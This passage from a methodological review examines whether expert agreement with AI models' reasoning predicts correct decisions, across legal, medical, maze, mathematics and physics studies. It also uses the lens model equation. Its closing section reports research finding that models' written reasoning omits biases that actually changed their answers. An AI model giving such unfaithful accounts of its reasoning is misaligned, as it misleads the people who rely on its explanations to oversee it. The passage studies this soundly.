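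The relationship between average agreement and average accuracy also differs by task. With the plain prompt, the two Gemini models had the highest agreement on sepsis and the lowest accuracy, although accuracy differed by only a few percentage points. On astronomical objects, Claude Haiku 4.5 had both the lowest agreement and the lowest accuracy. The researchers' statement that no *consistent* association exists fits these results better than their stronger description of agreement and accuracy as "orthogonal", or unrelated.

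### Better legal reasoning without better predictions

Raina and colleagues varied the quality of a model's reasoning to see whether its predictions improved. They gave GPT-5.4 three sets of instructions for the freedom-of-expression cases, which fall under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The first described only the task and the answer format. The second, written by a legal expert, explained the court's four-step test in detail. The third was a procedure that the model worked out from the court's official guide to Article 10.

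The three law students each rated the same 60 outputs for comprehensiveness and conciseness. The outputs came from 22 cases, with 20 outputs for each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Conciseness (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and format only | 3.95 | 3.87 | 82% |
| Expert's four-step test | 4.45 | 4.38 | 77% |
| Procedure drawn from the guide | 4.22 | 4.10 | 77% |

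The expert's instructions made the reasoning more complete and more concise, but accuracy did not improve. It fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case, which is not evidence that better reasoning reduced accuracy.

Across the individual outputs, too, comprehensiveness had little correlation with a correct prediction. The correlation of 0.08 mentioned earlier has a *p*-value of 0.55, which means that if there were no relation, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance 55% of the time. A modest relation remains possible. If the 60 outputs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.33, but several outputs came from the same case, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The predominance of violations and the narrow spread of the ratings would also make a relation harder to detect.

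The Turkish case about photocopies sent to a prisoner shows how a model can follow the court's steps without basing its decision on them. Given the expert's instructions, GPT-5.4 analysed at length whether the law provided for the interference, and wrote that the evidence strongly suggested it did not. Under the court's test, an unlawful interference is a violation, so the analysis could have stopped there, but the model went on to the remaining steps and did not treat unlawfulness as decisive. It also gave weight to a lower court's ruling that the Turkish Constitutional Court had overturned.

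The same case supports the argument that a model may depart from the court because it lacks information. The European Court accepted that the interference was lawful partly because neither side disputed it. That fact came from the parties' submissions, which the model had not seen.

Better reasoning did go with more correct decisions in the Korean issue trees, and what the students rated may explain part of the contrast. Lee and colleagues gave credit for reaching the court's conclusion on each issue. The students' ratings of comprehensiveness mainly concern how fully the model deals with a step, and a full discussion can still end in the wrong conclusion. The strong correlation in the Article 6 cases comes from a third measure, the similarity of fitted weights.

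### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Ratings of legal or medical reasoning depend on the judgement of the person or model doing the rating. Three groups of researchers avoided this by choosing tasks in which a program can check every step of a model's written reasoning, which they call a trace. Their experiments test whether the steps are valid, not whether experts agree with them, but they show whether a model needs valid steps to reach a correct answer.

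In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a path through it, and a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had found the path. A\* gives every cell it reaches a value,

*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the estimated number of steps to the goal. It always explores the cell with the lowest value next. A cell three steps from the start and an estimated four from the goal has a value of 7, so A\* explores it before a cell with a value of 9.

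The trained models wrote out a search of this kind before giving a path. A program replayed this trace and rejected it if, for example, it entered a wall, moved to a non-adjacent cell, or never reached the goal. One model found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 97.7% of those paths had valid traces. A second model, trained on mazes with loops, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct paths had valid traces. In another experiment, with less training data, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest.

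Valmeekam and colleagues show that a model can give a correct path after an invalid search. They argue that if validity reliably predicted correctness, every correct path would have a valid trace. That standard is too strict, since a useful predictor can have exceptions. Their checker also rejects a trace if the final path differs from the one the search found, so a valid trace practically guarantees a correct path.

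A further experiment supports the view more strongly. The researchers paired each training maze with the trace from a different maze, while keeping the correct path. These models never produced a valid trace, but they solved 83.3% of the first type of maze and 89.1% of the mazes with loops, more in both cases than the models trained on matching traces. A model trained on the first type without traces solved only 10.0%. Writing a trace therefore helped the models greatly, even when it did not describe the maze they were solving.

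Rewarding models for correct solutions did not reliably improve their reasoning either. After further training by reinforcement learning, the model trained on mazes with loops solved 89.1% of them, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model's share stayed at about 98%.

Puduppully and colleagues found a closer connection in grade-school mathematics. They used iGSM, a program that generates word problems and records which quantities each calculation needs. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, a model must add the number of salivary glands to the number of other organs. If it uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, its arithmetic is correct and the total is the same, but the step is invalid.

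The researchers trained a small model only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on harder problems. They used 4,096 problems at each level.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

On the hardest problems, just over half of these invalid traces were grammatical and had no arithmetic errors, so a reader who checked only the sums would have accepted them. The program rejected them only after comparing them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

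The 31.6% figure is consistent with validity and correctness being related. The model also gave 1,720 wrong answers at that level. If nearly all of those had invalid traces too, as seems likely given how strict the check is, answers with invalid traces were correct only about 30% of the time, while answers with valid traces were almost always correct. Some of the correct answers may also have been luck. The problems use arithmetic that wraps around to zero at 23, and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

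Swapping the training traces reduced accuracy much more here than in the mazes. On problems of familiar difficulty, the model trained on swapped traces was right 82% of the time, compared with 88% for a model trained without traces and 100% for the one trained on valid traces. On the hardest problems, it was right 17% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on valid traces. But when the researchers scrambled only roughly the first fifth of each training trace, the model matched the original even on the hardest problems, although none of its traces passed the check. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace can help a model calculate an answer without being a correct derivation that a person could follow.

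In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) report mixed results for question answering. Their traces had two steps, classifying the question and finding the relevant facts in a text. For example, when asked where a man had worked while he held another job, the model had to recognise that one period fell within the other and then pick out the right employer. The researchers trained small models to give correct answers after either correct or deliberately incorrect traces.

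On questions about overlapping dates, the smallest Qwen model answered 63.9% correctly after training on incorrect traces, 52.9% after training on correct ones, and 60.3% after training without traces. On real search queries, training on correct traces gave better results than training on incorrect ones (26.3% versus 20.3%). On a set of simple reading puzzles, 71.5% of one model's outputs had a correct answer but an incorrect trace, and 22.6% had both correct. Some errors in the traces were probably harmless, since a model can mislabel a question and still choose the right fact.

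Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces and correct answers were statistically independent. They found no significant relation and concluded that the two were independent, but a non-significant result cannot establish this. The models they tested were also the ones trained to write incorrect traces before correct answers, so the training itself had taught the models to separate the two.

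All three groups worked mainly with small models and narrow tasks, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to the most capable systems.

### Flawed traces with sound arguments

An invalid trace can still contain a good argument for its answer, because a strict check rejects the whole trace for one false step, even if the conclusion does not depend on that step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined such cases in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, as part of a study of how well models find errors in one another's reasoning.

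GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and wrote their solutions in numbered steps. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, and language models did so in all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed each label. In the end, 130 solutions had the right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained an error.

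Only two of those 24 lacked a sound argument for the answer. In eight, the model either corrected the error before concluding or made it in a line of thought it was only exploring. In another seven, the error was in a side remark, and the remaining seven contained a numerical or algebraic mistake that did not affect the conclusion.

In the two exceptions, the model reached the right answer by luck. Part of one question was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge of a violin. The model answered "down" because it predicted that the amplitude of the vibration would fall, but the question was about frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a theoretical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that the values above zero come in identical pairs. The two values it treated as a pair are about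 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

Validity and correctness were also closely related across the full set of solutions, with a correlation of about 0.81. All 130 solutions without an error had the right answer, compared with 24 of the 107 (22%) with an error. Part of this relation is automatic, since a wrong final answer is itself a false statement, and the reviewers had access to the right answers when they looked for errors. The correlation also concerns validity, not agreement with physicists.

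These findings weaken the evidence from invalid A\* traces more than the evidence from invalid mathematics traces. An A\* search explores many cells that are not on the final path, so a mistake in one of them may not matter. Errors in the mathematics traces are much less likely to be harmless. On the hardest problems, about 94% of the traces from the model trained on valid examples contained no unnecessary quantities, so a step that used the wrong quantity was usually part of the argument for the answer.

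The physics sample has only 24 solutions, and their labels are uncertain. The physicists and the language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error for 79% of the solutions that both reviewed, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 by personal judgement. In a pilot study, annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning, which accounts for a third of the 24 solutions.

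## Whether agreement and correctness are measured independently

In each of the two studies that found a correlation of 0.85, on the Article 6 cases and at the Johannesburg hospital, the same experts supplied both the answer key and the standard for good reasoning. Weller and Barkett estimated the court's priorities from 1,000 rulings and then marked the models against the same rulings. Bassett and colleagues compared the models' diagnoses and explanations with the work of the same pairs of specialists, and used one jury of language models to score both. Such overlaps can create or inflate a correlation between agreement and correctness.

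### The lens model equation

An equation from psychology shows how much of the correlation to expect from arithmetic alone when the weights are fitted. It comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study perception and set out in a 1952 book. People cannot perceive an object's distance directly, so they infer it from imperfect cues such as its clarity and the size of its image on the retina. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the cues to a lens between the person and the object, and traces the idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. One side of the lens represents how the cues relate to the truth, and the other represents how the person uses them.

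Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgement in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe one of his examples, in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. A standard IQ test supplied the answer key. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues turned the model into an equation, and the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year:

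*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

The averages in the table come from Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, who combined results from 259 judgement tasks.

| Symbol | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | Achievement: the correlation between the judge's decisions and the answer key | 0.55 |
| *G* | Matching: the correlation between what two regressions predict from the cues, one fitted to the answer key and one to the judge's decisions | 0.81 |
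| *R*ₑ | Predictability: how closely a weighted sum of the cues can follow the answer key | 0.79 |
| *R*ₛ | Consistency: how closely a weighted sum of the cues can follow the judge's decisions | 0.80 |
| *C* | The correlation between the errors of the two regressions | 0.05 |

The derivation starts by writing the answer key and the judge's decisions each as a regression's prediction plus an error, *Y*ₑ = *Ŷ*ₑ + *e*ₑ and *Y*ₛ = *Ŷ*ₛ + *e*ₛ. If *Y*ₑ and *Y*ₛ are rescaled to have a variance of 1, their correlation equals their covariance, the average product of their deviations from the mean. Multiplying out the two sums gives four covariances. The two between a prediction and an error are zero, because linear regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every cue, and the predictions are weighted sums of cues. The predictions have standard deviations of *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ, so their covariance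 is *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ. The errors have standard deviations of √(1 − *R*ₑ²) and √(1 − *R*ₛ²), and multiplying these by the correlation between the errors gives the second term.

The equation holds for any judge, any cues and any answer key, because its derivation doesn't depend on psychology or on the key being true.

In the inkblot study, four scores from the Rorschach test predicted IQ with an *R*ₑ of 0.479, and the clinicians' median achievement was 0.47. The median rose to 0.64 when they could also read what the patients had said during the test. The first term can never exceed *R*ₑ, so for a clinician who achieved 0.64, at least 0.16 must have come from the second term, because the clinician used information that a weighted sum of the four scores missed.

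### When the experts' decisions are the answer key

For the clinicians, *G* measures whether they weighted the inkblot scores in line with how those scores relate to measured intelligence. In the Article 6 study, the answer key is the court's own rulings, so *G* measures whether a model weights the cues as the court does, which is almost exactly what the agreement score measures. With linear regression and uncorrelated cues, *G* and the cosine similarity would be equal. Agreement and accuracy both come from the same two lists, the court's 1,000 rulings and the model's 1,000 decisions.

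A worked example shows how closely this ties them together. Suppose half the cases are violations and the model finds a violation half the time. Count each finding of a violation as 1 and each finding of no violation as −1. Both lists then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their correlation is the average of the products. A product is 1 when the model matches the court and −1 when it doesn't, which makes the correlation equal to the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. It follows that

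accuracy = 0.5 + *r*ₐ / 2.

Now let *R*ₑ be 0.4, *R*ₛ be 0.9 and *C* be 0.

| *G* | *r*ₐ = *G* × 0.4 × 0.9 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.21 | −0.08 | 46% |

These numbers are illustrative. The first and last values of *G* are the highest and lowest similarities that Weller and Barkett found before giving the models any guidance, but they did not report *R*ₑ, *R*ₛ or *C*. An *R*ₑ of 0.4 is plausible, since the court regression's AUC of 0.714 would correspond to about 0.37 if its scores were normally distributed in each group. An *R*ₛ of 0.9 is probably high. A judge who finds a violation whenever a normally distributed weighted sum exceeds zero has an *R*ₛ of about 0.8, because a straight line cannot reproduce the jump between answers. Using 0.8 instead lowers the top accuracy from 65% to 63%.

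If all the models had the same *R*ₛ and *C* and found violations equally often, their accuracies would rise in a straight line with *G*, giving a correlation of exactly 1. This would be true however the court reasoned, even if it decided badly, as long as the models were scored on matching its decisions. The arithmetic therefore predicts a strong correlation, like the one in the Article 6 study, for models that differ widely in similarity. Karelaia and Hogarth were likewise unsurprised by the correlation of 0.77 they found between matching and achievement across the 259 tasks, because it is consistent with the equation.

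The equation holds only approximately for the Article 6 scores, so the link is largely but not entirely algebraic. The penalised logistic regression that Weller and Barkett used doesn't produce errors with the exact properties that the derivation requires. Their approach is still justified, since Hamm and Yang (2017), in *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, note that linear regression is not the best choice for yes-or-no judgements. Correlated cues also make *G* differ from the cosine similarity.

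### What the algebra leaves open

The models varied widely in *G*, and this is a finding about the models because the equation does not determine how much they differ. If they had all weighted the evidence much as the court did, there would have been little variation in *G* to relate to accuracy.

Consistency also has to be measured. In the worked example, a model with a *G* of 0.84 but an *R*ₛ of only 0.3 would be right 55% of the time. It would have the court's priorities on average but apply them so erratically that they hardly helped. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues used the equation to find out which components mattered when clinicians with three levels of training predicted 30 patients' IQ scores. According to Dhami and Mumpower, who describe this reanalysis, the groups did not differ in consistency or in *C*, but the better-trained clinicians had higher *G*. Weller and Barkett could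 publish the same breakdown for each of their ten models.

A negative *C* can cancel the contribution of *G* to accuracy. In the earlier example with three cues, Model B treated a biased tribunal as evidence against a violation and matched the court in four of eight cases. Linear regressions on those decisions give a *G* of 0.33, with *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ both about 0.87, so the first term is 0.25. The regression residuals depend on the combination of all three cues and have opposite signs for the court and Model B in every case, so *C* is −1 and the second term is −0.25. The two terms sum to zero, so Model B's accuracy is at chance even though its fitted weights are somewhat similar to the court's.

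The credit study has the same overlap as the Article 6 study, since the bank's labels were both the answer key and the source of the bank's weights. Accuracy also depends on how often a model gives each answer. On the balanced set of 600 applicants, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated only 5.5% as good risks. Its accuracy was 52.5%, and would have been at most 55.5% even if all of those ratings had been right. GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks and was right 48.3% of the time.

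The low accuracy in the credit study is also roughly what the equation predicts. Before any guidance, the models' similarity to the bank ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. The AUCs that Weller and Barkett report correspond very roughly to an *R*ₑ of 0.47 and an *R*ₛ of 0.75. With those values, *C* at zero and evenly split decisions, the predicted accuracy is about 46% for the least similar model and 51% for the most similar. Their actual accuracies were 44.2% and 53.5%. With 600 cases, chance moves an accuracy near 50% by about two percentage points in either direction, so differences this small are a weak basis for estimating any correlation. The credit result therefore contrasts less with the court result than the two correlations suggest, because the models hardly varied in agreement.

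The Article 6 comparison has another overlap, which would be easier to remove. Weller and Barkett describe no test cases separate from the rulings used to fit the court's weights. For the bank's regression, they used cross-validation, which fits the weights on four-fifths of the cases, predicts the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every case has been predicted. If the 1,000 Article 6 rulings happened to include unusually many violations with long delays, a model that stressed delay would gain in both accuracy and similarity to the court. Fitting the court's weights on half the rulings and scoring the models on the other half would remove this shared effect of chance, but not the algebraic link, because the same court decided both halves.

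### One jury for diagnosis and reasoning

No formula links written explanations to correct decisions. The court supplied both the rulings and the expert reasoning for the freedom-of-expression cases, as it did for Article 6. Raina and colleagues still found almost no relation between agreement with that reasoning and correct decisions in the freedom-of-expression cases. The problem with VALID is how it is scored.

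The three jurors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, each rated both the diagnosis and the reasoning in every output, and Bassett and colleagues averaged their ratings. A juror that rates a diagnosis as wrong may also mark down the explanation, even if the explanation is careful and cites the right findings. Part of that penalty would be legitimate, because an explanation for the wrong illness will usually give a different causal account from the panel's. A wrong diagnosis therefore makes a low reasoning score nearly automatic, even if the jurors are unbiased.

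It is unclear whether the jurors could measure the match at all, because Bassett and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what the jurors saw. According to the methods section, the jury received only the model's output and the reference standard, and had no access to the panel's reasoning. But the definition of the reasoning score requires a comparison with that reasoning, and according to the results section, explanations had to match it closely to score well. The doctors who rescored 30 outputs under conditions meant to resemble the jury's also received the panel's reasoning, which suggests that the jury did too.

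If the jury saw the panel's reasoning, its scores measure agreement with that reasoning, though knowing the diagnosis may have influenced them. If it saw only the diagnosis, it could judge whether an explanation supported the diagnosis and sounded medically sensible, but not whether it resembled the panel's reasoning. A correlation of 0.85 would then show little more than that a jury that knew the correct diagnosis gave higher scores to explanations that reached it.

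One published example suggests that human raters can also score a model's reasoning generously when its diagnosis is correct. A patient had collapsed with right-sided weakness and difficulty speaking. The specialists diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery, citing a CT scan that showed no bleeding. The model reached the same diagnosis, but wrote only that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", without reporting the result. The specialists still gave its reasoning 5 out of 5, even though that result distinguished a blocked artery from a bleed. This is a single case, and the other signs of stroke were clear.

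A general impression of each output could produce a sizeable correlation by itself. If it accounted for half the variation in each rating and the rest was unrelated, the correlation would be 0.5. To produce the whole 0.85, it would have to account for 85% of the variation in each, which is a lot, though not impossible if the jurors had only the panel's diagnosis to go on. The jurors ranked the models in nearly the same order, and their diagnosis scores changed little when the researchers repeated the scoring, but three jurors with the same information can share the same bias each time.

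The comparison with human ratings gives better evidence on whether the jury scored reasoning and diagnosis independently. The jury's reasoning scores correlated at 0.66 with the specialists' reasoning scores, and at 0.85 with the jury's own diagnosis scores. Psychologists treat a higher correlation between one rater's scores for different qualities than between different raters' scores for the same quality as a warning that ratings reflect the rater as well as what is being rated. The pattern is not proof here, because the 0.66 correlation covers 300 outputs and the 0.85 correlation covers 3,033, and averaging three jurors makes the jury's scores less noisy than a single panel's.

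Bassett and colleagues have the data for a better test, because both the specialists and the jury rated those 300 outputs. They could correlate the jury's reasoning scores with the specialists' diagnosis scores. A correlation near 0.66 would suggest that good explanations do accompany right diagnoses, since different raters agree only about that closely even when they rate the same quality. If it were near 0.3, much of the 0.85 would seem to come from using one jury for both ratings. The two sets of scores would still not be fully independent, because both the specialists and the jury knew the panel's diagnosis.

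### One model as coder and contestant

GPT-5.4-mini coded the cues in the Article 6 study and was also the model closest to the court, with a similarity of 0.844. Suppose it recorded a lack of legal help whenever a lawyer arrived late, and also treated late arrival as serious when deciding cases. Its decisions would fit its own coding better than another model's decisions would, and its fitted weights would be less noisy.

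Any such advantage was probably small. Grok 4.1 Fast did none of the coding and scored 0.842, while GPT-5.4-nano had the lowest similarity even though it comes from the same company as the coder. But mistakes in the coding would affect all ten models, because both the court's weights and theirs depend on it. Weller and Barkett do not describe checking the codes against human coders. Recoding a sample of cases with lawyers, or with a model outside the ten, would show whether the ranking holds.

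More seriously, the codes may contain hints of the ruling. A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights sets out the facts, then the court's legal assessment, then the result. A coder who read the whole judgment could copy the court's answer on, say, whether a tribunal's independence was in doubt, instead of deciding from the facts alone. Weller and Barkett took the cases from an existing public collection and do not specify which parts GPT-5.4-mini read. Even the facts may not be neutral, because the court summarizes them itself and may dwell on whatever mattered to its decision.

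Leaked rulings would make the cues better predictors of the court's decisions, which would raise *R*ₑ and the accuracy of any model whose weights resembled the court's. The AUC of 0.714 is evidence against a large leak, since cues copied from the court's conclusions should separate violations from non-violations much better than that. A few leaky cues among the 45 would be harder to notice. Researchers could test for them by coding the same cases twice, once from the facts alone and once from the full judgment, and comparing the two AUCs.

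### What an independent test needs

An independent test needs an answer key that does not come from the experts whose reasoning sets the standard. Dhami and Mumpower describe two student projects from 1954, only one of which had such a key. In the inkblot study, the clinicians' judgements could be checked against IQ scores. In the other, clinicians used psychological tests to judge how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, but no record of the outcome was available. Hammond could therefore compare a medic's weights with a psychologist's, but could not determine whether either was right. The Article 6 study resembles the anaesthesia study, except that it treats one of the two judges as the answer key. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded such comparisons, in which one person's answer key is other people's judgements, from their analysis of accuracy.

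Most of the evidence so far has the same overlap.

| Study | Standard for the reasoning | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Weller and Barkett, Article 6 | Weights fitted to the court's rulings | The same rulings |
| Bassett and colleagues | The panel's reasoning, or only its diagnosis | The same panel's diagnosis |
| Lee and colleagues | The issues in a Korean judgment | The final order in the same judgment |
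| Raina and colleagues | The court's reasoning in a judgment | The ruling in the same judgment |
| Havaldar and colleagues, sepsis | Criteria that specialists corrected in advance | Whether the patient developed sepsis |

The sepsis task comes closest to an independent test. It is from the study that found no consistent relation between agreement and correctness, but it is weak evidence against a relation because the models did little better than guessing.

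When the key is a later outcome, agreement with experts no longer implies accuracy by arithmetic, because the experts' own match with the outcome comes in between. Suppose the experts' weighted sums correlate at 0.8 with the best weighted sum for predicting the outcome, close to the average *G* of 0.81 that Karelaia and Hogarth found. Suppose also that a model's weighted sums correlate at 0.8 with the experts'. The rules of correlation then allow the model's match with the outcome to be anything between

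0.8 × 0.8 ± √(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.64 ± 0.36,

or from 0.28 to 1. At the top of this range, the model differs from the experts exactly where they are wrong. At the bottom, it has added errors of its own to theirs. A study with an outcome as its key could find out where real models fall, whereas a study that uses the experts' decisions has fixed the experts' match at 1 in advance. In mathematics and programming, a formal check can serve the same purpose as an outcome.

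When the model's reasons are written explanations, the test also needs separate raters. One group, or a program, would mark the decisions against the answer key without reading the explanations. Another group would compare the explanations with expert reasoning without knowing which decisions were right. It is easy to break this second condition, as in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, where reviewers could see the right answers.

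Hiding the answer key from the second group may not be enough, because explanations usually state their conclusion and a specialist may recognise it as wrong. Researchers could delete the conclusion and ask raters to score the remaining claims one at a time, in random order and mixed with claims from other outputs. This would keep a general impression of the answer from influencing the ratings, but raters could no longer judge how the claims fit together. A less drastic design would leave the explanations whole but have one pair of specialists write the reference reasoning and another pair set the diagnosis, so that a single pair's idiosyncrasies could not raise both scores.

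## Whether the measured reasons produced the decision

Agreement with experts, however accurately a study measures it, should make a correct decision more likely only if the reasons being compared are the ones that led to the decision. If a model decides on other grounds, its stated reasons can match an expert's perfectly without making the decision more likely to be correct.

A study that measures a model's stated reasons instead of its actual ones can underestimate how strongly agreement with experts is related to correctness. Suppose expert agreement with the actual reasons correlates at 0.4 with correctness and at 0.5 with expert agreement with the stated reasons. If agreement with the stated reasons is related to correctness only through agreement with the actual reasons, the study will find a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Unfaithful explanations could therefore account for part of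 the weak relation in the freedom-of-expression cases and in T-FIX.

A model that has already settled on the right diagnosis can easily write a textbook explanation for it. Good explanations would then accompany right diagnoses, as they did in Johannesburg, even if the explanations played no part in producing the diagnoses.

### Fitted weights

Fitted weights come from a model's decisions, so the model cannot improve them by writing persuasive explanations. But a regression can only assign weight to the cues that researchers coded, and it may weight those cues incorrectly.

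If a decision-maker relies on a cue that the study did not code, the regression attributes its effect to the coded cues that correlate with it. For example, a doctor might rate the risk of sepsis only by how ill the patient looks, in a study that codes only temperature. If appearance and temperature correlate at 0.6 and both have a variance of 1, temperature gets a weight of 0.6, even though the doctor did not use it. In the Article 6 study, this problem probably affects the court's weights more than the models', because the judges had the whole file and the models had only a structured profile.

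A weighted sum also gives each cue the same influence in every case. Suppose Judge A decides by whether the delay is long if the applicant is in detention, and by whether the applicant lacks a lawyer if not. Judge B does the reverse. If the three cues are independent and each is present in half the cases, a linear regression gives both judges weights of 0.5 on delay, 0.5 on the missing lawyer and 0 on detention. The cosine similarity between their weights is 1, but they reach opposite decisions in the half of cases that have a long delay or a missing lawyer but not both.

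Correlated cues cause the opposite error. Suppose two standardized cues correlate at 0.9, and one judge uses only the first while another uses only the second. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine similarity is 0. But each judge's scores are the values of the cue that judge uses, so the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. If the cues are normally distributed and each judge says yes to every above-average score, they make the same decision in about 86% of cases.

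For any two lists of weights *a* and *b*, the correlation between the predictions is

*a*ᵀ*Σb* / √(*a*ᵀ*Σa* · *b*ᵀ*Σb*),

where *Σ* is the table of correlations between the cues. Cosine similarity is the same formula with all the correlations between different cues set to zero. Ignoring them can also make two judges look too similar. With the same two cues, weights of (1, −1) and (1, −0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the predictions correlate at only 0.68.

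Weller and Barkett used a ridge penalty, which changes these figures because it spreads weight across correlated cues. In a linear regression, a penalty equal to a tenth of each cue's variance would turn (1, 0) and (0, 1) into roughly (0.73, 0.23) and (0.23, 0.73). The judges' similarity would rise from 0 to 0.57 even though neither judge had changed a decision.

Researchers can guard against this by also comparing the predictions case by case, and Weller and Barkett include the correlation between predictions among their secondary measures. If two judges' predictions nearly always match, the difference in their weights hardly affects accuracy on similar cases. The difference starts to matter when the cues no longer occur together, as in the hospital where families drive the sickest patients in.

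It also helps to know how well the weights reproduce the decisions they were fitted to. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which fits weights to language models that grade other models' answers, reports this as "linear explainability". In the credit study, the cues predicted the five models' decisions (AUCs from 0.91 to 0.94) much better than the bank's labels (AUC 0.78).

### Highlighted passages

Attribution methods score each word or passage of a text by its apparent influence on a model's output. Some use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the model's internal representation of a word changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up this effect as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. LIME hides random sets of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear regression to the results, so it shares the weaknesses of fitted weights. Other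 methods use the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word when processing the others.

Two common checks test whether the highlighted passages influenced the prediction. Suppose a model is 90% confident of a violation given the full text and 50% confident given a blank one, a gap of 40 points. If the passages alone bring its confidence to 80%, they restore 30 of the 40 points, and their normalized sufficiency is 0.75. If removing them from the full text lowers its confidence to 70%, a drop of 20 points, their normalized comprehensiveness is 20 out of 40, or 0.5.

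Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, applied both checks to European Court of Human Rights cases and then asked legal experts about the passages. They took LEGAL-BERT, a small language model trained on legal text, and trained it further to predict from the facts whether the court had found a violation. It reached an F1 score of 0.77 on a balanced set of cases.

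The study compared two ways of extracting passages. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that preserves the model's prediction by itself and weakens the prediction when removed. ISR tries several attribution methods and passage lengths for each case, then keeps the combination whose selected text changes the prediction most when removed.

One legal expert marked the important passages in ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. This expert read only the facts, but knew which article was at issue and that the court had found a violation. For each case, a second expert then read the first expert's passages and those from each method, 30 sets in all, without seeing the surrounding text. The second expert judged whether the passages in each set together supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

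| | Random passages | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Cases in which the passages failed both of the expert's criteria | not judged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC did best on both automatic checks, but the expert rejected most of its selections. Many of the extracted passages were unreadable fragments, such as "agreement . 7 . on" and "sold the", which ISR selected from a Russian case about a flat. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them, which preserved the order of events.

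The experiment shows that passages can score well for influence on the prediction and still be useless as legal reasons. It is weaker evidence of what LEGAL-BERT relied on. A fragment of a date may have influenced the prediction, or the method may have highlighted the wrong words. In a further test, Namazov and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words and retrained the model. On this test, ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention weights did better than both. The sample was also small, with one expert judging ten cases, and LEGAL-BERT is far less capable than current chatbots.

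An older approach builds the selection of passages into the model. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) trained one part of a model to choose paragraphs and another to predict from those paragraphs alone. The task was to predict which articles an applicant had invoked, which is easier than predicting the ruling. The best version used about 31% of the paragraphs. In 50 cases that a lawyer had annotated, its choices scored an F1 of 48.3 out of 100 against the lawyer's, compared with 30.2 for random choices. The models in the study often treated references to medical examinations as signs of torture, even without concrete evidence of torture.

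This design ties the passages to the prediction more closely, but not completely. The model reads all the paragraphs together before choosing some, so a chosen paragraph's representation can contain information from the others. The paragraphs it left out were also informative, since predictions from them alone had an F1 score of 55.9, compared with 70.5 for the chosen ones.

The paragraph numbers that GPT-5.4 cited in the freedom-of-expression cases are a different kind of evidence, because the model listed them itself and no one tested whether removing those paragraphs would have changed its prediction.

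### Stated reasons

Most tests of whether a model's stated reasons are faithful add an irrelevant cue to the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models biased prompts, such as ones with worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or with an answer attributed to an authority. The bias changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

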